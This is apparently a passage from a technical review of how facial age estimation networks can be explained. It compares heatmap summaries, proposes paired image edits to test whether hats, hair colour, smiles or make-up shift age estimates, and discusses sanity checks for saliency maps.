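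*The differences in essential facial areas for impressions*, a study of how networks judge traits such as attractiveness, offers a partial method for analysing *sex*. It averaged Grad-CAM maps separately over 200 male and 200 female images, then tested whether each pixel's average was above zero, correcting for the large number of tests. Grad-CAM normally discards negative scores, so an average above zero is easy to reach. Testing whether a region's score differs between men and women would be more informative.

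### What the summaries of age models found

The first summary compared here comes from *Learning Expectation of Label Distribution for Facial Age and Attractiveness Estimation* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2020). It concerns DLDL-v2, a network that, like DEX, averages ages weighted by their probabilities. Maps of example faces from three age groups highlighted different regions in each group. Gao, Liu and colleagues also covered parts of all the test photographs to see where this increased the error. In 2021, the canonical saliency maps of John and colleagues showed cues for age all over the face. *FP-Age* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2021) built a network that gives each facial region a weight, and found that the order of regions by weight was much the same at all ages. FaceX followed in 2024.

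| Summary | Model's output | What it measures | Regions that stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, maps | Age in years | Evidence for the likely ages | Infants: between the eyes. Adults: eyes, nose, mouth. Seniors: forehead, brows, eyes, nose |
| Gao and colleagues, covering | Age in years | Increase in error | Nose and eyes |
| John and colleagues | Ten age groups | Loss of confidence when covered | Many parts of the face |
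| Lin and colleagues | Age in years | Attention weights | Eyes and mouth highest, nose lowest |
| Sarridis and colleagues | Two age classes | Grad-CAM score per pixel | Usually the region of a planted cue |

None of these summaries breaks down its results for age by sex or skin tone.

Unlike the others, FaceX was tested on whether it could find a planted cue. Its developers trained classifiers on photographs in which one feature matched the label 99% of the time. In one test of gender, 99% of the women wore lipstick and 99% of the men did not, and the lips ranked first among the 19 regions. In six tests with age, the region of the planted cue ranked first for smiles, earrings, lipstick and necklaces, second for blond hair and third for glasses. The only age test that included hats planted them together with glasses. One of the two regions ranked first and the other fourth, but the published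 ranks don't show which.

A region's high rank is convincing evidence that the summary detected a planted cue only if the region ranks lower without that cue. The study allows this comparison for gender but not for age. Planting blond hair moved the hair from 18th place to 3rd, which is good evidence that the summary can detect a cue. The lips ranked first with planted lipstick, but they also ranked first in a gender classifier trained on the ordinary photographs. That classifier may have used lipstick too, because lipstick and gender are strongly correlated in the original collection. In a classifier trained on a more balanced collection, the lips ranked 13th.

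### Why the summaries disagree

The clearest conflict is over the nose, which Gao and colleagues found to be among the most important regions and Lin and colleagues found to be the least important. The results differ partly because Lin and colleagues used attention weights, which are not attributions.

FP-Age uses a parsing network to divide the picture into 11 regions. It splits the more abstract image features into 11 groups, restricts each group to one region, and multiplies it by a weight between 0 and 1:

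V(k) = a(k) · M(k) · U(k)

Here U(k) is the group of features for region k, M(k) marks the region's location, and a(k) is the attention weight. A nose feature of 10 with a weight of 0.3 becomes 3, while an eye feature of 2 with a weight of 0.9 becomes only 1.8. Later layers can amplify, discard or reverse either value. The network could also halve the nose weight and double the nose features without changing any age estimate.

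The weights also control only part of the information, because finer features from an earlier layer bypass them. A version of the network that used only these finer features had an MAE of 5.01 years, compared with 4.68 for the full model. The nose could contribute through these features whatever its weight. Lin and colleagues show that the weighting improves accuracy, but that doesn't mean the weights measure importance.

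In their results, the "background" had a higher average weight than the skin. They think this may be because their parser counts beards, glasses and accessories as background. It may well count hats too, but we can't tell from such a mixed class whether hats matter.

The maps by Gao and colleagues have a different problem. For each age k, the network has a map A(k) of the evidence for that age, and the final map is an average weighted by the probabilities:

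map = Σ p(k) · A(k)

A region is red if it supports the ages to which the network assigns high probability. On a 25-year-old's face, a red region could be evidence for 25, so red doesn't mean the region raised the estimate. A region can even be red without affecting the estimate, because the network computes the probabilities only from the differences between the ages' scores. If the nose adds the same amount to every age's score, it becomes redder on the heatmap, but the probabilities and the estimate stay the same.

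Their covering test avoids this, but it measures changes in accuracy rather than changes in the estimated age. They replaced squares of 32 × 32 pixels with the average of the training images and recorded how much the MAE rose. If a hat raises the estimate for a 50-year-old woman from 50 to 59, covering it could reduce the error, and the hat would get a negative score even though it changed the estimate by nine years.

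John and colleagues measured the drop in confidence in an age group, which again doesn't show whether a cue raises or lowers the predicted age. Their photographs came without ages, so they used DEX's estimates as labels. The cues they found across the face are therefore the ones a network uses to reproduce DEX's estimates, and these might differ from the best cues to true age.

The crop also makes a difference. Lin and colleagues give their network the whole picture, warped to enlarge the face, so a hat can influence the features. Gao and colleagues crop the picture to the face. The summary by John and colleagues covers only the face surface.

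Even with the same crop, data and heatmap method, different networks can produce different average heatmaps. Gaya-Morey and colleagues trained twelve networks to recognise facial expressions and averaged about 500 heatmaps for each expression and network. Eleven of the networks had accuracies between 80% and 84%, yet their maps differed. For most expressions, maps from the deeper networks with ImageNet pretraining resembled one another, while maps from the shallower networks without pretraining formed a second, more varied group. The study can't separate the effects of depth and pretraining because they went together, but it does show that an average map describes one network and not the task in general.

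This makes it hard to say how the important regions change with age. According to Kalyakulina and colleagues, a 2017 study by Agustsson and colleagues found that the forehead and the space between the eyes were important for young people, and the chin and neck for seniors. In the DLDL-v2 examples, the heatmaps for seniors were instead red over the forehead, brows, eyes and nose. *Explainable deep learning reveals a stagewise temporal deterioration* describes a model that sorts Chinese women aged 18 to 60 into six stages of facial ageing. Its Grad-CAM maps highlighted the nose and the area around the mouth in younger women, and increasingly the area around the eyes in older ones. Each of these studies found a different change with age, and Lin and colleagues found none.

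### Do the eyes matter most?

The eyes rank high in most of these summaries and in some newer work. *Improving Face Age Prediction by Using Multiple-Angle Photos* averaged Grad-CAM maps over whole test sets, including one of prisoner photographs, and found the nose, mouth and eyes among the most important areas. However, Grad-CAM tends to highlight the centre of the face whatever the task, so this result adds little evidence that the eyes in particular matter.

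Stronger evidence comes from networks that are given only the eye area. *Age and Gender Estimation from Face and Ocular Smartphone Images* (2026) compares such networks with full-face ones on 11,299 frontal photographs from the Adience collection. With eye images, the best network placed 59.0% of faces in the correct one of eight age groups, compared with 57.6% for the full face. When neighbouring groups also count as correct, the full face did better, at 95.2% compared with 93.1%. The best models' exact accuracy had a standard deviation of about four or five percentage points across the five parts of the test, so the eye area did about as well as the whole face.

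The "eye area" is large, though. Each of the two eye crops measures 105 × 105 pixels and the face crop measures 224 × 224, so the eye crops' combined area is about 44% of the face crop's. They include a good deal of skin, and probably the eyebrows and the bridge of the nose. The researchers also resized every crop to 113 × 113 pixels, so the eye networks received the eyes at more than twice the resolution, in each direction, that the full-face network did. A full-face network that received the eyes at the same resolution might do better.

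The experiment shows that the eye area contains enough information to estimate an age group, but a full-face network may not rely on it. The mouth, cheeks and forehead might be enough without the eyes. Altering the eyes in a photograph and running the same model again tests more directly whether it relies on them.

Little evidence exists on which facial regions drive the predictions of the newest transformer and multimodal age estimators. Some multimodal models, such as the one in *Focal-RegionFace* (2026), can describe selected parts of a face in words. Such a model may accurately describe the skin around the eyes as wrinkled, but that doesn't show that the wrinkles determined an age estimate.

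The evidence therefore supports the claim that the area around the eyes, including the skin, is among the most informative parts of the face for its size, but not the general claim that the eyes matter most. None of the summaries shows how many years this area contributes to the predicted age, or that it contributes more than the rest of the skin. There is even less evidence about hats, because only one summary has a separate hat region, and its age test used a classifier whose training photographs had been chosen to make hats a cue.

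## Testing whether a hat or hair colour changes the estimate

If a heatmap highlights a hat, the hat may be affecting the age estimate, but the heatmap doesn't prove it. A paired edit can test this by comparing the estimates for two versions of one photograph that differ in a single feature. If the estimator returns 33 with the hat and 30 without it, the hat added 3 years to that estimate. The test needs only the estimates, so people who can't inspect the model can also run it on commercial software.

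A paired edit shows the same person in the same light with the same expression in both versions. Comparing photographs of people who wear hats with photographs of people who don't would be easier, but the two groups differ in much more than hats. Balancing them soon becomes impossible, as De Coninck, Leroux and Simoens point out in *Mitigating Bias Using Model-Agnostic Data Attribution*. CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, has 40 yes-or-no labels for each face, so a perfectly balanced set would need equal numbers of photographs for all 2^40 (about a trillion) combinations of labels.

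### Designing a paired edit

Before making any edits, the researcher should state the suspected cue as a claim that the result could contradict. "A white hat raises the estimate more than a dark hat of the same shape" is specific enough, but "the model uses the hat area" is too vague. Stating the claim first also guards against selective reporting. If twenty edits have no real effect, on average about one of their 95% intervals will exclude zero by chance.

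The edit should then change only that cue. To test colour, it's better to recolour a hat than to remove it, because removing it also changes the outline of the head and the shadow on the forehead, and means inventing the hair underneath.

Any edit to the image might shift the estimate a little, so the test needs a control edit of the same size and brightness that lacks the suspected cue. For a white hat, the control could be a white patch of equal area on the person's jacket.

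For each face i, the effect of the edit is the difference between two estimates:

d(i) = f(edited photograph i) − f(original photograph i)

The report should give the mean of these differences, an interval for the mean, and their spread. With n people and a standard deviation of s, an approximate 95% interval is

mean ± 1.96 · s / √n

The interval shows how precisely the test measured the average effect, and the standard deviation shows how much the effect varies from face to face. If some people appear in several photographs, each person's differences should be averaged first, because n is the number of people.

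The faces should cover all ages, with results broken down by age group, because an effect can reverse with age and average out to zero. The original observation came from a baby, but testing only babies could miss the effect, since a network can associate pale hats with white hair without a hat changing its estimate for a baby.

### White hats and white hair

Suppose a researcher makes four versions of the same 200 faces and gets these invented results:

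| Version | Mean estimate | Change from bare head |
|---|---|---|
| Bare head | 30.0 | |
| Dark hat | 30.5 | +0.5 |
| White hat | 33.0 | +3.0 |
| White hair, no hat | 34.0 | +4.0 |

Covering the head with a dark hat adds 0.5 years to the estimated age, and changing the hat from dark to white adds another 2.5, so most of the white hat's effect comes from its colour. Whitening the hair also raises the estimate (last row), as it would have to if the model treats the white hat as white hair.

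If the 200 differences between white and dark hats have a standard deviation of 4 years, the interval for the colour effect is 2.5 ± 0.55, or about 1.9 to 3.1 years, so the average effect is clearly above zero. But if the differences follow a bell curve, the white hat still lowers the estimate on about a quarter of the faces, so the average would be a poor prediction of the effect for any one person.

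Pairing makes the interval narrow. Suppose the researcher had instead put dark hats on 200 people and white hats on 200 others, and the estimates within each group had a standard deviation of 20 years. The interval would be 2.5 ± 3.9 years, which includes zero, so the researcher couldn't tell whether white hats raise the estimate.

These results favour an explanation based on colour, but there is more than one. The main candidates predict different patterns:

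| Explanation | Dark hat | White hat | White patch on the jacket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any hat adds years | Rise | Same rise | No change |
| The hat hides a youthful forehead | Rise | Same rise | No change |
| A white hat resembles white hair | Little change | Rise | No change |
| Any large bright area adds years | Little change | Rise | Same rise |

The white patch distinguishes the last two rows. If it also adds 2.5 years, general brightness can explain the colour effect without the hat's resemblance to hair. If it adds nothing, the position of the white area matters. If it adds 1 year, about 1.5 years remain to be explained by the hat's position or its resemblance to hair, assuming the effects add up.

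The estimator may be responding to anything bright near the top of the picture, which a patch on the jacket doesn't rule out. To test this, the researcher can put a white panel on the wall just above a bare head. The researcher can also try a pale green hat, which is as bright as the white one but looks much less like hair. If it adds as many years as the white hat, the estimator is probably responding to brightness. To tell the first two rows apart, the researcher can push the dark hat back so that the forehead shows, or cover the forehead with a dark fringe.

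The small average for the dark hat could also hide larger effects in opposite directions. Suppose 40 of the 200 people already have white hair. A dark hat hides it, which might lower their estimates by 3.5 years, while the same hat raises the other 160 estimates by 1.5 years. The average is still (160 × 1.5 − 40 × 3.5) / 200 = 0.5 years, as in the table, even though covering the head has a real effect on most people's estimates. Whitening hair that is already white does nothing, so an average effect of 4 years across all 200 people means 5 years for the 160 whose hair changed colour. Results should therefore be separated by original hair colour as well as by age.

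### How edits mislead

A pasted hat often has hard edges, the wrong shadows or a slight tilt. The estimator was not trained on such pictures, so these flaws, rather than the hat itself, may change its estimate. Comparing a white pasted hat with a dark one helps because both have the same flaws. Real photographs avoid the problem. *K-FACE* (2021) describes a database of people aged 20 to 60, photographed with different accessories, poses, lighting and expressions. Two pictures of the same person, with and without an accessory, would make a good pair if the lighting and angle were the same.

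Image generators produce smoother edits but can change more than the researcher intended. They learn from photographs in which white hair and wrinkles usually go together, so whitening the hair may also age the skin. De Coninck and colleagues cite a study by Denton and colleagues in which using a generator to add heavy make-up also changed the hairstyle or hair colour.

To check for this, the researcher can paste the original skin back under the new hair. If that lowers the average for white hair from 34.0 to 32.5, the altered skin accounts for 1.5 of the 4 years and the hair for the other 2.5, the same as the hat's colour. The paste may leave a seam at the hairline, so the researcher should repeat it on an unedited copy.

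Generators also alter a photograph just by reproducing it, for instance by smoothing the skin. A fair test therefore compares two pictures from the generator, one with the edit and one without. If reproduction alone raises the age estimate by a year, comparing the edited picture with the original photograph would wrongly attribute that year to white hair.

Cropping can hide a hat's effect on the estimate or create one. If the crop removes the hat, editing the hat won't change the estimate. That result is correct for the whole system, but it doesn't test how the network responds to hats. A hat may also lead the face detector to choose a wider crop, which makes the face smaller and could change the estimate by itself. Using the same crop for both versions of the image isolates the network's response. Running the system with its automatic crop measures the effect a user would see.

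The detector may miss some edited faces, which then get no estimate. The researcher should report how many, since dropping them can bias the average if they are mostly faces with dark hats or faces of young children.

### Letting a generator find the cues

So far, the researcher has had to guess the cue. *Explaining in Style* (2021) describes StylEx, a system developed at Google that looks for cues automatically by generating counterfactual images. A counterfactual image shows how a photograph would have looked if one thing were different, such as the person wearing glasses, and the classifier's output for that image shows what the result would have been.

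StylEx uses a generator that turns a long list of numbers, called style coordinates, into a face. A second network, the encoder, computes these numbers for a real photograph. StylEx then raises and lowers one coordinate at a time and runs the classifier on every altered face. It keeps the coordinate with the largest average effect on the classifier's output, sets aside the photographs whose output this coordinate is enough to explain, and repeats the search on the rest.

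The researchers applied the method to a classifier that sorts faces into "perceived young" and "perceived old". They showed people animations in which a single coordinate changed and asked them to describe the most prominent change in one to four words. For the coordinate with the largest effect on the age classifier, every participant used the word "glasses". This is direct evidence that an age model can respond strongly to something that isn't a sign of ageing.

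The evidence has limits. People named the most prominent change, so they may have missed a smaller change to the skin or eyes that came with the glasses. The classifier has only two classes, so the effect can't be expressed in years. The ranking is also an average, and for one face in the paper, the five most influential attributes were not the ones with the largest average effect.

Changing up to ten attributes reversed the age classifier's decision on 93.9% of 1,000 photographs. When the researchers instead chose coordinates by how much they differed between the two classes, without checking their effect on the classifier, they reversed only 16.9% of decisions. Their own search still reached 93.0% with a standard generator trained without the classifier, so the difference comes almost entirely from how the coordinates were chosen. Features that distinguish old faces from young ones in a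 collection are thus a poor guide to what a model uses, which is a strong argument for testing suspected cues by editing.

Counterfactual images can also show which hair colour would change the estimate, whereas a heatmap can only mark the hair. According to *Explaining in Style*, earlier generators changed every relevant feature at once to move a face from one class to the other. An "older" version might have white hair, wrinkles and glasses together, so nobody could tell how much each contributed.

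### Smiling as a natural paired test

Photographs of the same person with two expressions allow a paired test. In *Biases in human perception of facial age are present and more exaggerated*, Ganel, Sofer and Goodale (2022) ran 480 photographs of 240 people, each with a neutral and a smiling face, through 21 age estimation systems, including programs from Microsoft and Amazon. Thirty students also estimated the ages, but each student saw only one photograph of each person, so that remembering the first could not influence the second.

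For women aged 20 to 40, the systems' average error rose from 4.62 years on neutral faces to 6.93 on smiling ones. The students' error rose from 4.46 to 5.03. The estimates themselves also show the direction of the effect:

| Faces | Systems, neutral | Systems, smiling | Systems' shift | Students' shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women 20–40 | 26.78 | 29.89 | +3.11 | +1.19 |
| Men 20–40 | 27.16 | 28.75 | +1.59 | +0.94 |
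| Women 40–60 | 48.83 | 49.14 | +0.31 | +0.03 |
| Men 40–60 | 48.02 | 49.10 | +1.08 | +1.12 |
| Women 60–80 | 64.68 | 63.43 | −1.25 | −0.43 |
| Men 60–80 | 66.36 | 65.17 | −1.19 | +0.42 |

A smile added about 3 years to the systems' estimates for young women, more than two and a half times its effect on the students' estimates. The systems' error rose by less than the estimate did, because on some faces the extra years corrected an estimate that had been too low. Smiling also increased the error for women over 60, from 9.23 to 10.77 years, but it did so by lowering estimates that were already too low. Comparing only the errors would therefore hide the fact that smiling raises estimates for young women and lowers them for women over 60.

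The averages hide large differences between systems. Smiling raised the mean estimate for young women in 19 of the 21 systems, by as much as 10.8 years in Face++, but lowered it by 1.8 years in EyeFace, so a test result from one system may not hold for another.

Ganel, Sofer and Goodale attribute the extra years to wrinkles that a smile makes around the eyes. These would stand out on a young face and add little to an old one, which fits the decline with age. But a smile also lifts the cheeks, narrows the eyes and often shows the teeth. The pairs measure the combined effect of these changes, so confirming the cause would require editing the wrinkles alone. The two photographs can also differ in the tilt of the head or the light. Random differences largely average out over 40 women, but a habit such as raising the chin when smiling would not.

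The wrinkles also don't explain why smiling lowered the systems' age estimates for older people. The researchers had seen a similar reversal when people judged the ages of older faces wearing masks, so they speculate that the systems rely heavily on the upper face.

The students showed a smaller effect. In earlier experiments by the same group, people judged smiling faces to be older but then said they had judged them to be younger. So even with human observers, asking what influenced an estimate is a poor substitute for measuring it.

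These systems date from 2020 to 2022. In their 2026 study, Ganel and colleagues say that the earlier comparison between people and machines is probably outdated. But they tested the ten newer models only on neutral faces, so their results don't show whether smiling still raises the estimated age.

### Make-up and cosmetic injections

Results need to be broken down by age because the same change can make younger faces look older and older faces look younger, as make-up does. Scientific American's *Makeup Makes Older Faces Look Younger, and Younger Faces Look Older* describes an experiment with 32 women aged about 20, 30, 40 or 50. The researchers photographed each woman under the same lighting before and after a professional artist applied her make-up, and 132 other women estimated the ages. PsyPost's *facemasks and makeup result in overestimation of age of young adult women* reports that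 full make-up added 1.4 years to the estimates for women of 20 and subtracted 1.5 years for women of 40 and 50. The average effect over equal numbers of women aged 20 and 40 would be almost zero, even though make-up changed how old both groups looked.

The same PsyPost article describes a design that would suit testing hats and hair colour. Thirty-three women each posed for four photographs, with and without make-up and with and without a face mask. The four combinations show whether the effect of one feature depends on the other. A researcher could use dark and white hair, each with and without a small dark hat, to measure directly how much of the hat's effect comes from hiding the hair.

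Both experiments used human judges, so they show how make-up affects apparent age but not how an estimator responds to it. A network trained on people's guesses might well reproduce the reversal, but one trained on true ages might not, particularly if many of the women in its training photographs wore make-up.

The best natural test of age estimators comes from cosmetic injections. Beaubrun, Pangelinan and King studied 1,990 before-and-after images of 390 people who had received treatments such as Botox (*Botox Detection and Face Analytics Using Deep Learning*). After treatment, the mean estimate fell by 1.43 years with the FairFace model and by 3.27 years with FaceXFormer, while MiVOLO's estimates remained stable.

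These treatments smooth the skin, so the drop suggests that the first two models use fine lines or something close to them. MiVOLO may be stable because it makes good use of signs that injections don't alter, or because it is insensitive to fine lines. Either way, stability is an advantage in a model of true age, which the treatments don't change, but a drop could be correct in a model of apparent age. Before-and-after pictures also tend to differ in make-up, lighting and expression, any of which could contribute to the shift.

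### What is known about grey hair and baldness

FaceAge estimates age from face photographs, and its developers applied it to cancer patients. The main text of the original article, *FaceAge, a deep learning system to estimate biological age from face photographs* by Bontempi, Zalay and colleagues (2025), contains no test of hair colour, baldness, glasses or make-up. It also reports no experiment that supports the most widely repeated statement about hair, which is that grey hair or balding matters less to FaceAge than subtle changes in facial muscle tone. That statement appears in ScienceAlert's *a revolutionary new algorithm picks your biological age from a photo*.

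The claim may still be true, but possibly just because of how the photograph is cropped. FaceAge's first network locates the face and prepares it for the second, which estimates the age. If the crop excludes most of the hair, the second network can hardly rely on it. Editing the hair in the full photograph and again inside the crop would show whether cropping is the reason.

Bontempi and colleagues discuss cosmetic changes and retouched pictures as a possible source of bias, because the training photographs include many actors. They argue that such pictures are probably a small part of the collection and that a large, varied dataset tends to average out biases. Averaging works for alterations unrelated to age, but if older celebrities have more cosmetic treatment than younger ones, the network learns to associate a treated face with a higher age.

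Baldness is worth testing because chemotherapy often causes hair loss, which could affect the age estimates of cancer patients. On average, FaceAge estimated the cancer patients to be 4.79 years older than they were, and Bontempi and colleagues interpret this kind of gap as a sign of biological ageing. In the palliative care group, one of three patient groups, about 60% had already had at least one course of palliative chemotherapy. If the model gives higher estimates for bald heads, part of the gap in that group could be a side effect of treatment. A paired edit that restores the hair would show how large that part is.

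The same research programme has since produced a successor, FAHR-FaceAge. *Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models for Health Recognition Using Face Photographs (FAHR-Face)* (Haugg, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports testing its robustness to cosmetic surgery, make-up, pose and lighting, but does not list hair colour or hats. There is the StylEx result for glasses, a large paired test for smiles and a moderate-sized one for injections, but none of these studies measures how many years an estimator adds when hair turns white.

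### When relying on grey hair is a fault

If such a test finds that white hair adds 4 years to the estimate, that isn't by itself a fault, because people with white hair are older on average. An estimator that didn't use hair would make larger errors on most faces.

Real photographs of people with known ages can show whether 4 years is the right amount. If the grey-haired and dark-haired people whom the estimator puts at 50 both have an average true age of 50, it is giving grey hair about the right weight. If the grey-haired people are really 45 on average and the dark-haired people 52, it is adding too many years for grey hair or for something that goes with it. A paired edit can then show whether the hair itself is responsible.

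The right weight for grey hair also depends on the population. Hair turns grey earlier in some groups than in others, and dyeing it is more common in some places. An estimator that gives grey hair the correct weight for the celebrities in its training set may give it too much weight for people who tend to go grey at 30. Even where the weight is right on average, a man who went grey at 25 can fairly complain if an overestimate of his age is used to make an important decision about him.

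Whether a model should use hair also depends on the purpose of the estimate. In a survey of a crowd's average age, using hair is harmless because nobody has a reason to change it to affect the result. In an age check, people gain from a particular result, so a cue that anyone can alter in minutes is weak evidence, even if it tracks age well in ordinary photographs. In *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) found that simple changes in appearance shift the estimates of most of the current models they tested. In a medical estimate, hair can mislead because treatment can change it without changing the rate of ageing.

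Unlike white hair, a white hat is not a sign of age, so an estimator that adds 2.5 years because the hat looks like hair is making an error. The remedy is to teach the network to tell hats from hair, for example by adding training photographs of people of all ages in pale hats. The network could then keep using real white hair to estimate age.

Removing hair colour as a cue is more drastic. De Coninck and colleagues propose a method for removing known biases, developed on classifiers that predict gender. They train a small network to recognise the unwanted feature, such as blond hair, from single patches of a photograph. They then add noise to the training pictures in the areas where this network is most confident, so that the main classifier can't learn from them. Little is lost when predicting gender, because blond hair is a misleading shortcut, but when estimating age the noise would also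 hide a receding hairline and real grey hair. The developer of an age check would have to decide whether the protection is worth a larger average error on people who haven't changed their hair.

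## Checking that the heatmap reflects the model

A paired edit measures the effect of one cue, while a heatmap covers the whole photograph, including regions nobody thought to edit. The heatmap is useful evidence only if its scores depend on the model and match what the model does. Several checks can test this, and each can catch faults that the others miss. *MCIR* (2026), which proposes a way to score interdependent features, has a sensible rule for combining such checks. The researcher sets a tolerance for each check beforehand, and a good result on one can't make up for a failure on another.

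### Do the scores add up?

The quickest check is to add up the pixel scores and compare the total with the estimate minus the reference age. If the estimate is 50 and the reference age is 40, the total should be about 10. A total of 9.8 passes, since the epsilon rule always loses a little of the score. A total of 3 or 25 fails, usually because the program contains an error or its rules don't suit the network.

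Passing proves little because the check concerns only the total. A different person's heatmap would pass if it were rescaled to add up to 10, and so would a map that assigned all ten years to one background pixel. *XpertAI* proves that if the scores for every range expert add up correctly, so do the scores for any weighted combination of experts. This guarantees the right total for each question a user might ask, but not that the years are assigned to the right parts of the image.

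### Does the map change when the weights change?

A network with random weights returns meaningless ages, so heatmaps of its estimates should look different from the trained network's. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this into a test. They replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output towards the pixels, and made a new heatmap after each step. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others unchanged. In a related test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. For an age estimator, shuffling the labels would mean giving each face somebody else's age.

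Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation failed, because its maps stayed almost the same however many layers were random. A later study found that a bug in the code had exaggerated this similarity for the early layers, but the method still failed without the bug. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several groups of layers had become random, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost at once. In an age heatmap, the eyes and hairline could therefore still stand out when red and blue no longer meant anything, so the comparison should use signed scores.

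Heatmaps can easily mislead people because many resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that needs no training and doesn't use the model. On a face, the strongest edges are around the eyes and mouth, at the hairline and along the brim of a hat. People would also expect the cues for an age estimate to be in these places.

*Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps* (2023) makes a similar point about maps that simply highlight the centre of the face. To rule this out for its own method, the study loaded weights trained for unrelated tasks into the face recognition network. The maps turned into nonsense, so the method passed. A method for explaining age estimates from brain scans also passed. *Explainable Brain Age Prediction using coVariance Neural Networks* (2023) found that certain brain regions set people with Alzheimer's disease apart from healthy people, and that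 this regional pattern was much weaker in 100 untrained networks of the same design.

### Why some LRP maps hardly depend on later layers

Some LRP rules do badly on this test. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) explains why, and its explanation covers the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0, which the hat study used in its convolutional layers.

With this setting, every unit divides its score among its inputs in positive shares. Suppose each layer has two units, A and B. Unit A passes 70% of its score to A in the layer below and 30% to B, while unit B passes 40% to A and 60% to B. The table shows how a score of 10 years is divided at each lower layer when it all starts at A and when it all starts at B.

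| Layers passed | Start at A: years at A and B | Start at B: years at A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 and 0 | 0 and 10 |
| 1 | 7 and 3 | 4 and 6 |
| 2 | 6.1 and 3.9 | 5.2 and 4.8 |
| 3 | 5.83 and 4.17 | 5.56 and 4.44 |
| 4 | 5.75 and 4.25 | 5.67 and 4.33 |

After four layers, the two results are nearly the same. If A stood for wrinkles and B for white hair, the heatmap would no longer show which one raised the estimate. It would still pass the first check, because the scores add up to 10 in every row.

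Sixt and colleagues prove that long chains of positive shares behave like this under fairly mild conditions. They also found that, with α = 1 and β = 0 throughout a VGG-16, the maps explaining "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" for the same picture were almost identical. In another test, they kept the network and the picture fixed, sent random scores back from an upper layer, and compared the resulting patterns in lower layers. For most of the methods, including LRP with α = 2 and β = 1, the patterns became nearly identical apart from their strength. The basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT, a method that lets positive and negative scores mix on the way down, did not have this problem.

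Sixt and colleagues also tested a mixture of rules very similar to the hat study's on the same type of network, but with a different rule in the dense layers. Randomising the weights mostly changed how strongly each broad area of the maps stood out. The fine pattern within an area stayed much the same.

This happens because a convolution mixes only neighbouring positions. The dense layers determine how many years go to each broad area, and the convolutional layers then spread those years in a pattern that hardly depends on the values they receive. VGG-16 halves the resolution five times, so a 200 × 200 pixel photograph becomes a grid of about 6 × 6 cells. The heatmaps in the hat study can therefore reflect the model when they show the top of the baby's head gaining importance as the reference age rises, but they are much weaker evidence on whether the fabric, brim or hairline was responsible.

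### The case against randomisation tests

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, defend methods that do badly on the test. They have a stake in the debate, since the group includes several developers of LRP and three researchers who worked on the hat study, but their objections are specific.

The first concerns how researchers measure the change. They usually compare the two maps with SSIM, a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. One of its factors is

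(2σ(AB) + C) / (σ²(A) + σ²(B) + C)

where σ²(A) and σ²(B) are the variances of the two maps within a small patch, σ(AB) is their covariance and C is a small constant. Unrelated noise has a covariance of about zero, which makes the factor tiny. A method that produced fresh random noise every time would therefore get an excellent result, although its maps would be worthless. Gradients are noisy in deep networks, which may be part of the reason they do so well.

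Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising the upper layers changes less than expected. The lower layers still respond strongly to some parts of the picture and weakly to others, and strong activations usually dominate the output even when the weights above them are random. According to their formula, if one group of units has activations three times as large as those of another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 10% chance of contributing more.

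Binder and colleagues randomised the upper layers of a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet and made LRP maps for several photographs. Facial features, hats and the outline of a fish still stood out, while the surface of a lake and the grass stayed irrelevant. They consider this correct, because the lower layers respond to a hat and not to flat grass. But it also means that a hat can stand out in a heatmap even when the upper layers have learned nothing about it.

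In networks with skip connections, which copy the output of one layer past the next, randomising a layer may barely change the prediction. Binder and colleagues found that a ResNet-34's scores for the 1,000 classes before and after randomisation were clearly correlated. When the prediction barely changes, the heatmap should also stay nearly the same.

They recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation affects the map, not to rank methods that pass. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) adds that the result depends on the task. On pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label, even guided backpropagation passed.

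These are good reasons not to choose between methods by how much their maps changed, but they don't resolve the problem with α = 1 and β = 0. Sixt and colleagues sent random scores back through an unchanged network and the maps still came out alike, so the similarity can't be explained by randomised weights having too small an effect. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) accepts that such methods are insensitive to the weights, but proposes that their maps represent the information in the picture that the network used, not a score for each input. If that is right, red on the baby's hat may show that information from the hat reached the decision, but the number of years attached to it means little.

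A practical way to run this test on an age estimator is to randomise only the dense layers and compare the hat's share of the signed scores before and after. If the share stays the same across several randomisations, the map can't be evidence that the network learned to link hats with age.

### Deletion and insertion tests

A map can depend on the weights and still rank the regions wrongly. In a deletion test, a program replaces the regions of a photograph one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring one, and records the estimate after each step. In an insertion test, it starts with the replacement image and puts the regions of the photograph back in the same order. If the ranking is good, the estimate falls quickly during deletion and rises quickly during insertion.

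For classifiers, the usual measure is the area under the resulting curve, because the confidence in a class normally drops to about zero. An age estimate doesn't do this when an average face replaces the photograph, so *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) uses the area between the curve and a straight line joining its ends.

Suppose an estimator returns 60 for a photograph and 40 for the average face. Replacing the eyes lowers the estimate by 16 years, replacing the hat by 6 and replacing the cheeks by 3, while replacing the mouth raises it by 5. If these effects simply add up, the straight line runs through 60, 55, 50, 45 and 40, and four possible rankings give these results:

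| Order of replacement | Estimates | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes, hat, cheeks, mouth | 60, 44, 38, 35, 40 | 33 |
| Eyes, hat, mouth, cheeks | 60, 44, 38, 43, 40 | 25 |
| Hat, eyes, cheeks, mouth | 60, 54, 38, 35, 40 | 23 |
| Mouth, cheeks, hat, eyes | 60, 65, 62, 56, 40 | −33 |

The area is the sum of the gaps between the line and the estimates. In the top row these are 11, 12 and 10 years. For n regions whose effects add up, it can also be calculated directly:

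area = Σ ((n + 1)/2 − j) · Δ(j)

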